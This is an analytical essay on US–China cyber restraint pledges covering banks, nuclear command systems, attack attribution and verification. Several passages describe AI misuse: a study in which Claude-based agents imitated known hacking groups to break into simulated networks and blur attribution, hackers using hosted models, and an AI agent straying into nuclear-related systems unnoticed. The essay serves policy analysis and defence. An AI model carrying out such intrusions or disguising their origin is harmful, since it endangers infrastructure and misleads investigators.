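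North Korea has much less to lose than either country. In 2016 hackers sent thirty-five fraudulent requests from Bangladesh's central bank to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, trying to steal nearly $1 billion, and got $81 million. Their tools deleted records of the requests and stopped the printers that would have logged them. R Street Institute's *Toward a global norm against manipulating integrity of financial data* says North Korean agents may have been responsible. A US–China pledge would not bind North Korea, and Maurer and colleagues did not expect such states to comply. They argued that countries that had made the promise would be more united in punishing those that broke the rule. In such a case the duty to assist would probably matter more than the promise of restraint.

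### AI and the banks in 2026

Officials' recent fears about banks focus on criminals and terrorists. In May, Bessent said the US Treasury was working with the eleven largest American banks to fix software flaws after the Mythos announcement (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The European Central Bank's head of supervision gave the chief executives of about 110 banks until 31 October to submit plans for handling AI-related cyber threats (Colliander 2026, *Nya hotet mot bankerna stavas AI och inte kredit*).

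In August Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, told G20 ministers that cyber risk from the most advanced AI was the financial system's "most immediate concern". He asked firms to prepare for an attack that disrupts several of them at once or hits technology they share (Martin, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, 2026). In November the European Central Bank warned that AI could favour attackers, partly because banks have unequal access to the best models (EconoTimes, *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks*, 2026). Yong (2026), in *When machines attack*, adds that the same models can help banks find flaws and respond to incidents faster.

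AI makes self-interest a less reliable safeguard because it reduces the skill an attacker needs. Criminal gangs and isolated states have the least to lose from a banking panic, and AI probably helps them more than it helps governments that already employ skilled hackers.

A financial pledge would at least suit Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue with China and deals with American banks on these flaws. But Maurer and colleagues said in 2017 that no international forum brought financial officials together with the security agencies that such a pledge would restrain. They suggested that each government, or its military, could add its own declaration.

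### Nuclear power plants and nuclear command

"Nuclear systems" has two very different meanings. One is nuclear power plants, which are civilian infrastructure, so a general pledge would probably protect them as part of the electricity supply. The pledge should still name reactors, because China's legal categories do not list them separately. Elizabeth Vish's rule against presence in control systems would also suit reactors, and there are few enough plants to list by name. An attacker who only wanted a blackout could cause one at a substation without risking a radiation leak.

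Nuclear command, control and communications is the network of satellites, radars, command posts and communication links that warns leaders of an attack and carries their orders to nuclear forces. The 2024 promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons does not prohibit either country from hacking the systems that inform those decisions.

*China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed US–China work on cyber threats to nuclear command, control and communications. Experts from Carnegie and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies worked on it for four years, and the Chinese side consulted Cai Cuihong, among others. The experts relied on public sources because most details of these systems are secret. The study does not cover nuclear power plants.

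### How spying could look like a first strike

The danger comes from what James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces depend on the same equipment. Some Chinese early-warning radars may serve both kinds of force. Levite and colleagues say China may also use one command system for both its conventional and nuclear missiles. The Pentagon is connecting sensors and communications across the military services in a project that officials have described as "intertwined" with nuclear command.

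Suppose American and Chinese warships are in a standoff, and American hackers break into the network behind one of those radars only to learn whether it can detect American aircraft. Chinese engineers find the intrusion but cannot tell what the hackers intend. A veteran cyber operator quoted in the study said, "when you are in, you are in." The access needed to copy the radar's data could also let the hackers blind it or feed it false readings.

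Chinese leaders would then have to guess why someone had entered a system they need to detect a nuclear attack. Disabling the radar would be a sensible first step if Washington planned to destroy China's missiles before launch. Chinese leaders know that their arsenal is much smaller than America's and that the United States has used cyber operations against North Korean missiles. The 2021 study also noted that US policy toward China, unlike US policy toward Russia, was not based on each side being able to destroy the other.

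Even if the hackers had only copied radar data, Beijing might respond by raising the alert level of its nuclear forces or letting local commanders launch if they lost contact with the capital. American intelligence would notice some of this activity and could take it as a sign that China was about to fire. Each government would then have a reason to strike before it lost the ability to do so.

Acton (2018) warns of a similar misreading once conventional fighting has begun. The United States might attack a radar or communications system to win the conventional war, and the other side could mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. He thinks cyber operations against shared systems could be especially risky and that China seems particularly worried about them. In *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) argues more generally that cyber warfare raises the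 risk of a conventional war turning nuclear by accident.

No intrusion is publicly known to have set off such a chain of events, so the argument rests mostly on reasoning. Chinese experts also have an interest in portraying American hacking as dangerous. Still, such a misreading is plausible. American agencies disagreed about malware in a stock exchange even though they had time to investigate, while a Chinese general might have to judge an intrusion within hours. An AI agent collecting data across many networks could make a misreading more likely, because it might enter a shared system without anyone on its side knowing that the system had a nuclear role.

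### Why both sides keep looking

Governments have good reasons to spy on these systems. Intelligence can warn of an attack, but it can also show that no attack is coming or that the other side has raised its alert level only to protect itself. A president who knows this may be less likely to panic, so a complete ban on spying could make panic more likely even if it removed the risks created by spying itself.

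The two militaries also have wartime uses in mind. Jon Lindsay writes in the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that states have reasons to enter these systems to gather intelligence in peacetime and to help destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in war, although secretly gaining control of the systems is extremely difficult. Levite and colleagues think the United States would probably use cyber and conventional attacks in a war with China before considering nuclear ones. China, whose doctrine is to use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack, would want early warning of one.

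### What the 2021 study recommended

Levite and colleagues explored a promise by both countries not to enter the core of each other's nuclear command systems, and described three main ways to make it work. In the most ambitious version, the governments would agree on a general description of the forbidden parts, such as command posts, warning satellites and their power supplies. In another, each could give the other a list of some of its own systems. In the least demanding version, neither would reveal anything in advance, but a government that found an intruder in a core system would tell the suspected country, which would have to withdraw at once or give a reassuring explanation.

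The Chinese participants generally welcomed these ideas, and said restraint would reduce the pressure on China to enlarge its arsenal and raise its alert levels. The Americans largely did not, because they feared that giving up the ability to disrupt Chinese missiles would weaken deterrence, and they doubted that China would keep its word or that anyone could verify that it had. The Chinese side also had less to give up, since its participants doubted that China could attack American nuclear command as effectively as the United States could attack China's.

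The two groups swapped positions on outside hackers. Both agreed that a third party could cause a crisis by posing as one of the two governments. The Americans wanted each country to control hackers who acted under its direction, from its territory or with its tools, but the Chinese doubted this was feasible in the political climate of the time. Levite and colleagues also suggested sparing warning satellites and requiring approval at the highest level before any attack on nuclear command.

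Their recommendations for each government's own conduct are easier to carry out. Senior officials would review risky cyber operations for their technical, legal and political consequences, and the people who run nuclear forces and cyber operations would rehearse possible accidents together. The two countries could then compare their safeguards in general terms. Perkovich and Levite (2021) argued in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* that neither country needed to wait for the other. An American president could, for example, order that no one enter a Chinese warning system without his approval.

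### How the narrow pledges compare

| Promise | Clarity | Shared interest | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| General infrastructure | Disputes over shared substations, ports and data centres | Mixed, since both militaries value access | Blackouts are visible, idle implants mostly are not |
| Financial records | The forbidden act is clear, the limits on implants less so | Strong in normal times, weaker under sanctions | Slow tampering may stay hidden for a long time |
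| Nuclear power plants | Clear, with few sites | Strong against causing a radiation leak | A shutdown is visible, though its cause may not be |
| Nuclear command | Core systems are secret and partly shared with conventional forces | Strong against accidental war, weak on giving up intelligence | Very hard, because neither side will allow inspection |

The financial pledge is easier to sign than the others, except for protection for reactors, which the governments could write into a general pledge. It is not the easiest to check, because a bank might take months to discover that someone had been changing its records. It also would not remove any implants from water plants. It would be useful mainly because the duty to assist would give the two governments regular practice in answering each other's requests about hacking, which they have hardly had since 2017.

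Maurer and colleagues also raised, but did not settle, the problem that a narrow promise can seem to permit everything outside it. Like a pledge limited to AI, a narrow promise would need to state that other commitments still stand.

For nuclear command, a promise that requires no lists of protected systems seems most achievable. Each side could keep its secrets until it found an intruder, and the other side would then only have to withdraw. But the victim would have to reveal that it had detected the intrusion and that the system mattered. A government might prefer to watch the intruder quietly in peacetime, but it would have a much stronger reason to speak up in a crisis, when it feared a first strike, provided the two militaries had already agreed on whom to call.

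## Can an attack be traced to a government in a way both sides accept?

Investigators can often trace a cyberattack to a government well enough to convince their own leaders, but the accused government almost never agrees. American and Chinese experts studied this problem in *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a joint volume from the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Lu Chuanying, one of its editors, writes that no country has ever acknowledged its intelligence services' part in a cyberattack. A restraint pledge would therefore have to work even when the side that breaks it denies responsibility.

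### From a machine to a government

If a pump at the water utility switches itself off, operators must establish that it was an attack before asking who was responsible, because a software fault could look the same. Iran seems at first to have mistaken the centrifuge failures caused by Stuxnet for ordinary malfunctions, according to Ariel Levite and June Lee's chapter in the volume.

If someone did attack the pump, investigators compare clues to identify the attacker. Conscia, a security company, lists the hackers' servers, software, choice of targets, working hours and traces of language. Each clue is weak alone, because several groups can use the same server or buy the same tool, and a hacker in one country can keep another country's office hours. Investigators grow confident when many clues fit together and match a known group's earlier intrusions.

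These technical clues can usually identify a machine. Xu Manshu, a contributor from the Shanghai institutes, distinguishes the machine from the person typing and from the party ultimately responsible. Identifying the person or the responsible party usually also takes intelligence, such as an informant or an intercepted message. Even then, Levite and Lee write, the accuser has to judge whether a government chose to attack or an overzealous or corrupt official acted alone. A pledge between governments depends most on that judgement, for which the accuser can usually publish the least evidence.

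### The case against Unit 61398

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group it called APT1. Mandiant had watched the hackers connect to their attack servers 1,905 times. In 97 percent of these connections, the hackers used internet addresses registered in Shanghai and computers set to simplified Chinese. Some also exposed themselves by reusing online nicknames.

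In February 2013, the American security firm Mandiant traced hackers' internet addresses to the part of Shanghai where Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army had its headquarters. Mandiant allowed for one explanation other than the unit's involvement, that a different secret organisation with similar resources was working nearby. In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers by name. The prosecutors did not publicly trace the hacking to an order from the army's leaders or the Communist Party.

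Beijing rejected the charges. *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace* (Harold, Libicki and Cevallos, 2016), a RAND study based partly on interviews in Beijing, reports that in May 2015 Chinese experts still insisted that China could not negotiate formally while its officers were under indictment. But the same experts rarely denied that China hacked foreign companies for economic gain. In September 2015, Xi promised that his government would not do so, without admitting that it ever had.

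### Convincing leaders, allies and the accused

A president can act on secret evidence and on probabilities. After hackers attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, American officials told The New York Times that the NSA had already been inside North Korea's networks. Evidence gathered that way may satisfy the White House, but outsiders cannot check it. Harold and colleagues suspect that the gap in confidence between officials and a fair-minded outsider may be impossible to close.

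Allies are easier to persuade than the public because governments can show them some intelligence in confidence. But allies may support an accusation without checking the evidence. Levite and Lee say some join American accusations out of deference. Xu argues that a joint accusation is more credible but leaves the same gaps in the proof. Allies may also accept only part of a case, as the EU did in 2021 when it traced the Microsoft Exchange attack to Chinese territory but not to the Chinese state.

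To accept that it was behind an attack, the accused government needs evidence it can examine and some reason to concede. The latest American accusation would give Beijing neither. Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that hackers tied to China are "most likely responsible" for recent intrusions at the CIA and the FBI. That is enough for American officials to act on, but Beijing could reply that "most likely" is not proof and that hackers tied to China need not work for its government.

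Whether the accused government accepts the attribution hardly matters for a unilateral threat. Obama could threaten sanctions in 2015 without a confession. A mutual pledge is different because each side keeps it partly in return for the other's restraint. If Washington punishes a breach that Beijing sincerely believes never happened, Beijing will see the punishment as the breach and may consider itself released from the pledge. The pledge therefore needs either evidence that both sides accept or a remedy that doesn't require the accused side to confess. Lu notes that accused governments have sometimes denied an operation and quietly stopped it, which could be an acceptable outcome for the victims.

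### The bargain RAND tried out in Beijing

Harold and colleagues consulted five American specialists and then put a three-part proposal to Chinese officials, officers and scholars. Each country would promise not to attack the other's critical infrastructure, and not to spy on it, since a victim cannot tell spying from preparation for an attack. They would also agree on how to determine who was responsible for an intrusion and what consequences the guilty side would face.

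The interviewees liked the ban on attacks. They neither accepted nor rejected the ban on spying, though they understood the reasoning behind it. Attribution was the main obstacle, because the United States believed it could catch China cheating, while China doubted that it could catch the United States. Harold and colleagues thought China was right to worry, because Chinese hackers hid their tracks less well than American ones and Chinese defenders were worse at finding and identifying intruders. If both sides had broken an agreement equally often, most of the violators caught would have been Chinese.

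The study suggests that Washington share some of its insight into attribution in exchange for Beijing accepting common standards of evidence and credibly committing to prosecute violators. The Americans would not have to hand over secrets, because private security companies had become good at attribution and could teach much of it. The United States had done something similar with nuclear weapons, encouraging other countries to adopt permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, because it was safer if rivals had them too.

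Harold and colleagues concede that China would learn how to hide its intrusions better, but they think the loss would be modest because China already denied responsibility in the face of considerable evidence. Hiding better would also take Chinese hackers more time and effort, so they might attempt fewer intrusions. And if China were better at attribution, a third country would find it harder to fool China by posing as the United States.

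The interviewees reacted favourably to this trade, but they were not negotiating for their government. The promise to prosecute is its weakest part, because it is hard to imagine Beijing prosecuting PLA officers, or Washington prosecuting NSA staff, for following orders. American help is probably also worth less to China now, because Chinese security companies have begun to publish their own accusations, and in 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged NSA agents. Common standards of evidence would still be useful, because China has published much less proof for its claims than Washington has for Volt Typhoon.

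### What the Chinese contributors asked for

The three Chinese chapters in Levite and colleagues' 2022 volume all object to how the United States makes accusations, but they propose different remedies. Fan Yang, a law professor at Xiamen University, wants accusations to meet a standard of proof. International courts have used standards ranging from a bare indication that a claim might be true to proof beyond reasonable doubt. For public accusations, Yang would by default require "clear and convincing" evidence, which makes a claim substantially more likely to be true than not. The accuser would have to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim, and more if it planned to retaliate. The United States and Britain hold that international law does not require them to disclose any evidence.

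Yang would also require the accuser to consult the accused privately, within a time limit, before making the accusation public. The World Trade Organization handles trade disputes in a similar way. The accused government could then correct its conduct without public humiliation, and the two sides would have less reason to argue over proof. A state that retaliated on bad evidence might be held responsible for the mistake.

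Xu doubts that assigning blame for attacks achieves much. In the SolarWinds case, hackers reached American agencies through an American software supplier, so the location of the last machine used in the attack did little to identify who was behind it. Xu would put more effort into defence and into an international mechanism that helps countries investigate together.

Lu complains that access to evidence is unequal. American investigators can draw on internet companies, domain-name organisations and financial agencies on American territory. Chinese investigators cannot, so Beijing may see gaps in a case that Washington considers solid.

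### What the American contributors answered

Jon Bateman of Carnegie reviewed American accusations against foreign governments and found none that later proved wrong. He adds that only someone with access to classified files could confirm this. His finding is a fair reply to the charge of recklessness, but it does little to persuade a government that cannot see those files. Bateman also says Washington won't stop making public accusations, because it uses them to warn defenders, rally allies and satisfy voters, as well as to deter the accused.

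Levite and Lee argue that a government's control over its own population is also evidence. If hackers keep operating from a country that watches its citizens closely, and its authorities ignore repeated warnings, those authorities are probably at least tolerating them. Yang insists that a state is not responsible for an attack merely because it came from its territory, and that failing to stop hackers is a lesser wrong than sending them. But on both views, a government's response to a warning is important, and the accuser can observe that response, unlike a secret order.

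Scott Collard, a US Navy officer, suggests as a model a 1972 agreement under which the American and Soviet navies complained to each other privately about dangerous manoeuvres and met every year to review them. A navy could discipline a reckless captain without a public quarrel. Collard admits that hackers are harder to identify than most ships, and they more often work for someone outside the military.

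In the conclusion, Lu and George Perkovich of Carnegie recommend a version of this for hacking. The victim would complain privately, and the suspected government would investigate, report back and say what it had done to prevent a repeat. The victim could use its own intelligence to check whether anything had changed, and could make the accusation public if nothing had. They add that Washington is unlikely to give up public accusations without credible assurances that China will act on private ones.

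### What AI hides and what it records

AI weakens some of the clues that investigators rely on. A hacker who writes poor English can now send a flawless email. QuoIntelligence's *AI Moves Deeper Into the Intrusion Cycle* (2026) estimates a 75 to 85 percent chance that AI-written content will make language a worse guide to an attacker's origin.

AI can also help one group imitate another. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) used a public catalogue of hacking groups' habits to instruct agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five known groups, three of them Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean. In twenty trials, the agents attacked two simulated networks, each with an AI defender. They broke into the company network in all ten trials there, and between 55 and 80 percent of the techniques they used on it appeared in the public profile of the group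 they were imitating. Every agent began by scanning the network and guessing passwords, so an investigator would have had almost no way to tell the groups apart from the early stages.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that attribution based on techniques is collapsing, which goes further than their results. Many groups share common techniques, and an overlap of 55 percent may not fool a careful analyst. The agents also never used phishing to get in, wrote custom malware, encrypted their communications with the machines they controlled or tried to destroy evidence. Several of the researchers work for a company that sells AI security tools. According to a Lawfare article, AI is good at detection but struggles with deception. If so, a convincing forgery would be harder to produce than a rough imitation. Still, a government that relied mainly on familiar techniques to name a culprit would now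 be taking a bigger risk.

Identifying the AI model used in an attack would do little to show which government was responsible. *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2026) proves that in realistic settings nobody can trace a text to one particular model from the text alone, even with unlimited samples, because different models can produce the same outputs. The number of candidate models doubles about every six months, by a conservative count in the paper's 2024 version. Even a perfect match would not identify the attacker, since Chinese state hackers have used an American model and anyone can download a Chinese one.

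The company that runs an AI model may know far more about an attack than the victim does. When hackers use a model hosted on its maker's servers, their instructions pass through those servers. Anthropic used records of such instructions to reconstruct the Chinese spying campaign of 2025 in detail. It has since matched the activity of 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 to 482 specific hacking techniques. A log of what the attacker asked the model to do can be better evidence of purpose than anything left on the victim's computers.

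Logs may not identify the attacker, though. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Anthropic requires queries to its Fable model to be kept for 30 days. The intruders at Littleton stayed for ten months, so most such records would have expired before anyone looked, unless the company had noticed the misuse itself. Even a surviving log may show only a false name and a rented server.

Beijing might not trust the company either. The Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations, according to *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. Chinese officials could therefore easily dismiss Anthropic's logs as coming from an interested party.

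Users download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, so the developers have no such records. An article in Lawfare describes a low-skilled attacker who relied on Claude and GPT models, and says the same person could now get similar results from Qwen 3.6, a Chinese model, on a private computer. A military planning to break a pledge would have a strong reason to run a model this way to avoid leaving records.

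AI can also help investigators. In *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, Adamov and Carlsson (2025) gave ChatGPT and older statistical tools the evidence from a Russian attack on Ukrainian government bodies in January 2022. Some clues overlapped with one unit of Russian military intelligence, but the evidence for another was strong, especially when the model received extra intelligence. Human investigators had already settled on the second unit, so the study did not test AI on an unsolved case. Confusing the two units would not have mattered for a pledge between governments, because both belonged to the same Russian agency.

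### Who could judge a complaint?

Harold and colleagues considered a standing US–China body to investigate alleged attacks. Both governments would find it harder to reject a conclusion their own experts had helped reach. But Chinese members might not be free to blame the PLA, and China might fear that Americans would run the body, give China little say, and mostly investigate accusations against China.

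A larger body would dilute both countries' influence. Lu proposes one under the UN, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. One of RAND's interviewees suggested the same model, but another objected that far more people use the internet than work with nuclear material. China might also distrust experts from countries friendly to the United States. Another interviewee expected Russia to obstruct any wider negotiation.

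Lu and Perkovich acknowledge that governments will not reveal intelligence sources to an international body, which is the most serious objection to every version of the proposal. An agency that proved its case with evidence from an informant in a hacking unit would lose him and might get him killed. The body would therefore have to judge who ordered an attack without the most direct evidence.

Neutral engineers could report whether a cyberattack had stopped a water utility's pumps, how the software worked and which servers had sent the commands, even if they couldn't tell which government was responsible. The utility would have to give them its damaged controller and network logs, which would reveal something about its defences, but no spy agency would have to share secrets. If one of the servers was in Shanghai, a US–China pledge could require China to preserve its records, cut it off and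 report back within a fixed time, and the United States would have to do the same for a server in Virginia.

Refusing to answer a complaint would itself break the pledge, so the victim would not have to prove who ordered the attack. The penalty for refusing should be lighter than for a proven attack, in line with Yang's distinction. A guilty government could still cooperate just enough to avoid the penalty, by closing one server and blaming criminals, and then attack again from somewhere else. Each new complaint would make it harder to believe that criminals were responsible, but a patient attacker might need only one more attempt to succeed.

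## Can restraint be verified while intrusions continue?

A government keeps a restraint pledge by not attacking, so its rival has no action to inspect. If a US city's water pumps run all year, the engineers know that nobody has stopped them, but not whether a Chinese officer could stop them tomorrow. To find out, they would have to look for preparations, mainly implants, which are pieces of hidden code left in a system. Until an implant is used, it could be used for either spying or sabotage.

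In 2015, the Harvard scholar Joseph Nye asked how anyone could verify the infrastructure promise then under discussion, and what it would be worth if nobody could. Goldsmith answered that it couldn't be verified and wouldn't be worth much.

### Inspectors, satellites and break-ins

Goldsmith thought the two governments could check a cyber agreement only by agreeing on inspections or by relying on their own intelligence. He expected neither country to let inspectors into the places where its hackers work.

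*Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) explains that inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, because people can write malicious software almost anywhere. The inspectors would also learn where those networks were weak. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because they can count equipment, seal it and measure radiation. *Verification in Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) points out that counting means little for a program that anyone can copy. Even finding many hacking tools would not prove a violation, since defenders need them too.

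Arms inspectors have had to distinguish between weapons that look alike before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could look for a physical difference because the missiles carried different warheads. Two copies of the same implant may be identical even if one government installed its copy to read data and another installed its copy to stop a pump. Only the governments' secret plans would show the difference in purpose.

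The remaining way to verify restraint is through intelligence. The first few US–Soviet nuclear treaties relied on intelligence alone, much of it from satellites, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Goldsmith thought hackers were far harder to watch than missiles, because they can operate from many places and hide in an enormous volume of ordinary traffic. He also noted that James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, had recently said that leaks and better foreign defences had reduced American agencies' access. A government that can see into its rival's networks when it signs a pledge may have lost that access a year later.

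A satellite also takes pictures from a distance, whereas the nearest equivalent for checking on hacking is breaking into the other side's networks. Borghard and Lonergan warn that a government that finds an intruder cannot tell whether the aim is to check compliance, steal other secrets or prepare an attack. It might assume an attack was coming and respond to that. More active checking by each side would therefore mean more intrusions that looked like violations of the pledge.

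Goldsmith added that an agreement that limits implants because they could lead to an attack might also outlaw the implants each side needs to catch the other cheating. How much this matters depends on where the ban applies. Elizabeth Vish's rule covers the control systems of utilities, where the NSA would not look for Chinese attack plans. It would look in the networks of the PLA's hacking units, which her rule leaves open to spying. A ban this narrow therefore avoids most of the problem, though a PLA officer who found the NSA in his network could still misread why it was there.

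### How much would a discovery prove?

The wording of the pledge affects what finding an implant proves. In an invented example, Washington thinks Beijing is as likely to be cheating as keeping its word. If Beijing is cheating, American defenders have an 83 percent chance of finding an implant in the systems they search.

Now suppose the pledge forbids preparing an attack but permits spying, and that permitted spying alone would lead defenders to find an implant 60 percent of the time. In 200 such situations, with Beijing cheating in 100 and honest in the other 100, defenders would find an implant in 83 of the first group and 60 of the second. Beijing is cheating in 83 of those 143 cases, so finding a Chinese implant in an American water plant would raise Washington's estimate of the chance that Beijing is cheating only slightly, from 50 percent to about 58 percent.

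If the pledge bans all access to these systems, software planted for spying would also violate it. Defenders might still find software left by a criminal gang or a third country. If that happens in 5 percent of the situations where Beijing is complying, defenders would find software in 88 of the same 200 situations, and Beijing would be cheating in 83 of those 88, or about 94 percent.

| What the pledge says | Chance of cheating after a find | Chance of cheating after a search finds nothing |
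|---|---|---|
| No preparing attacks, but spying permitted | 58% | 30% |
| No access at all | 94% | 15% |

A ban on access is easier to verify partly because Washington needs to establish only that Beijing broke the rule, even if it still doesn't know whether Beijing planned a blackout.

An 83 percent chance of finding a cheater is generous, given how long Volt Typhoon stayed hidden. If the chance were only 20 percent, a find under the full ban would still put the probability of cheating at 80 percent, but a search that found nothing would lower it only from 50 to 46 percent. A ban on presence can therefore make a discovery strong evidence of cheating, but it won't give governments the proof of good behaviour they may want. The 5 percent rate of innocent finds may also be too low, since criminals break into utilities too. If that rate were 20 percent and the other original assumptions held,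 a find would put the probability of cheating at about 81 percent.

To get this clarity, both countries would have to give up their access to each other's critical infrastructure, including any implants they describe as espionage. They would lose little intelligence from water plants but more from the electric grid, whose control systems might show how much power a shipyard or an arms factory is drawing. The military loss would be bigger. China would give up access to American utilities that it may value as leverage over Taiwan, and the United States would give up whatever similar access it has in China.

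### Utilities and security companies as witnesses

A utility can search its own network for intruders without asking Beijing's permission or breaking into anything. This is the least provocative check available, and it is useful even if the pledge fails, but it needs equipment that many utilities lack. In *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report, Ferren, Segal and Doshi say the US government and its private partners have limited knowledge of the scope and methods of Chinese hacking. They want Washington to put sensors on the systems that control physical infrastructure, require large technology providers to share what they see, and set up a national system for sharing threat information in real time.

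Placing sensors at many utilities would make up for some of the weakness of each sensor. If an intruder is in ten utilities and a search of each has an independent one-in-five chance of finding him, the chance that at least one search succeeds is 89 percent. Real searches are not independent, because a trick that fools one sensor will often fool the same model elsewhere, but a campaign across hundreds of utilities is still much harder to hide than a single implant.

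The utilities' findings would persuade Washington more than Beijing, which would have to take an American company's word for them. Private security firms might be a little more persuasive. Porter (2017), in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, argues that they had already served as witnesses to the 2015 pledge, when FireEye, where he was chief intelligence strategist, published its figures on the fall in Chinese intrusions. He thinks the firms' public reporting of the overall decline may have kept a few ambiguous cases from dominating the American debate.

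FireEye could see the trend because more than half of the Fortune 500 were its customers. Porter concedes that Chinese hackers could have become stealthier, switched to targeting companies without an outside security firm, or stolen American secrets from subsidiaries abroad. But he is almost certain that some security firm or victim would have noticed if theft had continued at the old volume.

His argument applies only partly to infrastructure. FireEye was counting intrusions by groups that broke into many large companies, whereas Volt Typhoon uses the victim's own software to avoid detection and has been found at a small-town utility. Porter also describes intruders in energy companies around the world who might have been spying, preparing to disable the network, or both, but nobody could establish which. A firm in that position can confirm the intrusion but not its purpose, which would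 be enough if the agreement banned intruders' presence in the network.

Beijing can also cite its own companies and experts. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times in August 2026, reported that they had exposed persistent American attacks on infrastructure. Neither government is likely to trust the other country's companies, which sell to their own government or depend on its goodwill. But the companies could publish enough technical detail for firms in other countries, such as Singapore or Switzerland, to look for the same intruders. Porter wants private firms to supply information but have no role in enforcement. He would leave the decision to accuse anyone to governments, since it involves law and diplomacy as well as evidence.

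### Implants that defenders have already found

The two governments could begin with intrusions they already know about. Washington might give Beijing a list of twenty water plants where it had found hackers it believed were Chinese, and ask that their access end by a certain date. Beijing could reply that it knew nothing about the intrusions and would look into them. If the hackers disappeared from all twenty plants, Washington would have learned that someone in Beijing was able and willing to order them out, without Beijing having to admit responsibility.

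China could submit its own list, with the National Time Service Center at the top. In August, according to Feng, Lin Jian of China's foreign ministry complained that Washington had never responded to the charge that the NSA had pre-positioned itself there. If China listed the center, American officials would have to decide whether they would remove software from a Chinese network without admitting that they had put it there.

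If hackers hold only stolen passwords, their disappearance would be a poor test of restraint. An intruder who has stopped logging in looks exactly like one who is waiting, and Volt Typhoon mostly waits. A better test would be for the utility to clean its network, change every password and then watch for the same hackers trying to return. American authorities have so far acted against intrusions without any agreement. In 2025 they removed malware from more than 4,000 American computers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*, and in August 2026 they seized platforms that Chinese hackers had used against NASA and the Federal Reserve. Those operations show what defenders can remove, but they don't test whether Beijing would hold its hackers back if it had promised to.

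Handing over a list would show the hackers which of their intrusions American defenders had noticed, and therefore which they had missed. The hackers could withdraw from the twenty plants on the list and stay in the others. Washington could limit the damage by naming only plants it was about to clean anyway. It could also keep a few known intrusions off the list to see whether the hackers withdrew from those too. If they withdrew only from the listed plants, that would show that Beijing controlled the hackers and was cheating.

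### Notices through a hotline

After the first lists, each government could notify the other of every new intrusion it discovered and give a date by which the access should end. One notice would prove little, but after fifty, both governments would have a record of how often the other replied, how long it took and whether the intruders came back. That record would distinguish a country whose hackers left every time from one that denied everything while the same group kept returning.

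The AI incident channel does not clearly cover such notices. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that Bessent described the September talks as covering uncontrolled AI agents and non-state actors who might use AI for cyber or biological threats. A PLA officer who installed an implant by hand would fall into neither category. The governments would have to widen the channel or send the notices through the military line they have promised to set up.

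Either side could also abuse the notices by sending vague complaints about plants where it had found nothing, hoping the reply would reveal something. Requiring a minimum of technical evidence in each notice would discourage this, but it would also reveal more about how the defenders work.

### Records held by AI companies

If hackers use a model on an AI company's own servers, the company's records may show them preparing an attack before any utility notices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some run by suspected state-sponsored groups. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Such intelligence could prompt a utility to search a system it would otherwise have left alone.

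Company records would be a lopsided check on a mutual pledge, though. They would help Washington catch Chinese hackers who used American models, but it is hard to imagine Anthropic telling Beijing that the NSA had used Mythos to study a Chinese power company. Beijing would want equivalent records from Chinese companies, which would be no more able to inform on the PLA than Anthropic would be to inform on the NSA.

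A downloaded model leaves no company records, and a military might lose little capability by using one. According to Brown, Bessent puts Chinese models at "80%, 90%" of the power of American ones. Company records are therefore more likely to catch a careless contractor than a violation planned by a state.

### Why counting AI chips would reveal little

Researchers have developed far more detailed ways to verify agreements on AI itself, which negotiators might hope to borrow. Most of these methods track hardware. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that software spreads easily and escapes monitoring. Advanced chips, by contrast, come from a narrow supply chain, and training a leading model takes thousands of them running for months.

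*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could verify that no large AI training run had taken place. They would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed, or the chips would report their own location. The operator would then account for how its chips had been used. If the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a large training run, the inspectors could rule one out.

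Baker, Kulp and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six separate layers of checks, including security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, power meters, and interviews with staff. They think states could eventually become confident in such a system, although engineers have yet to build or test many of the technologies.

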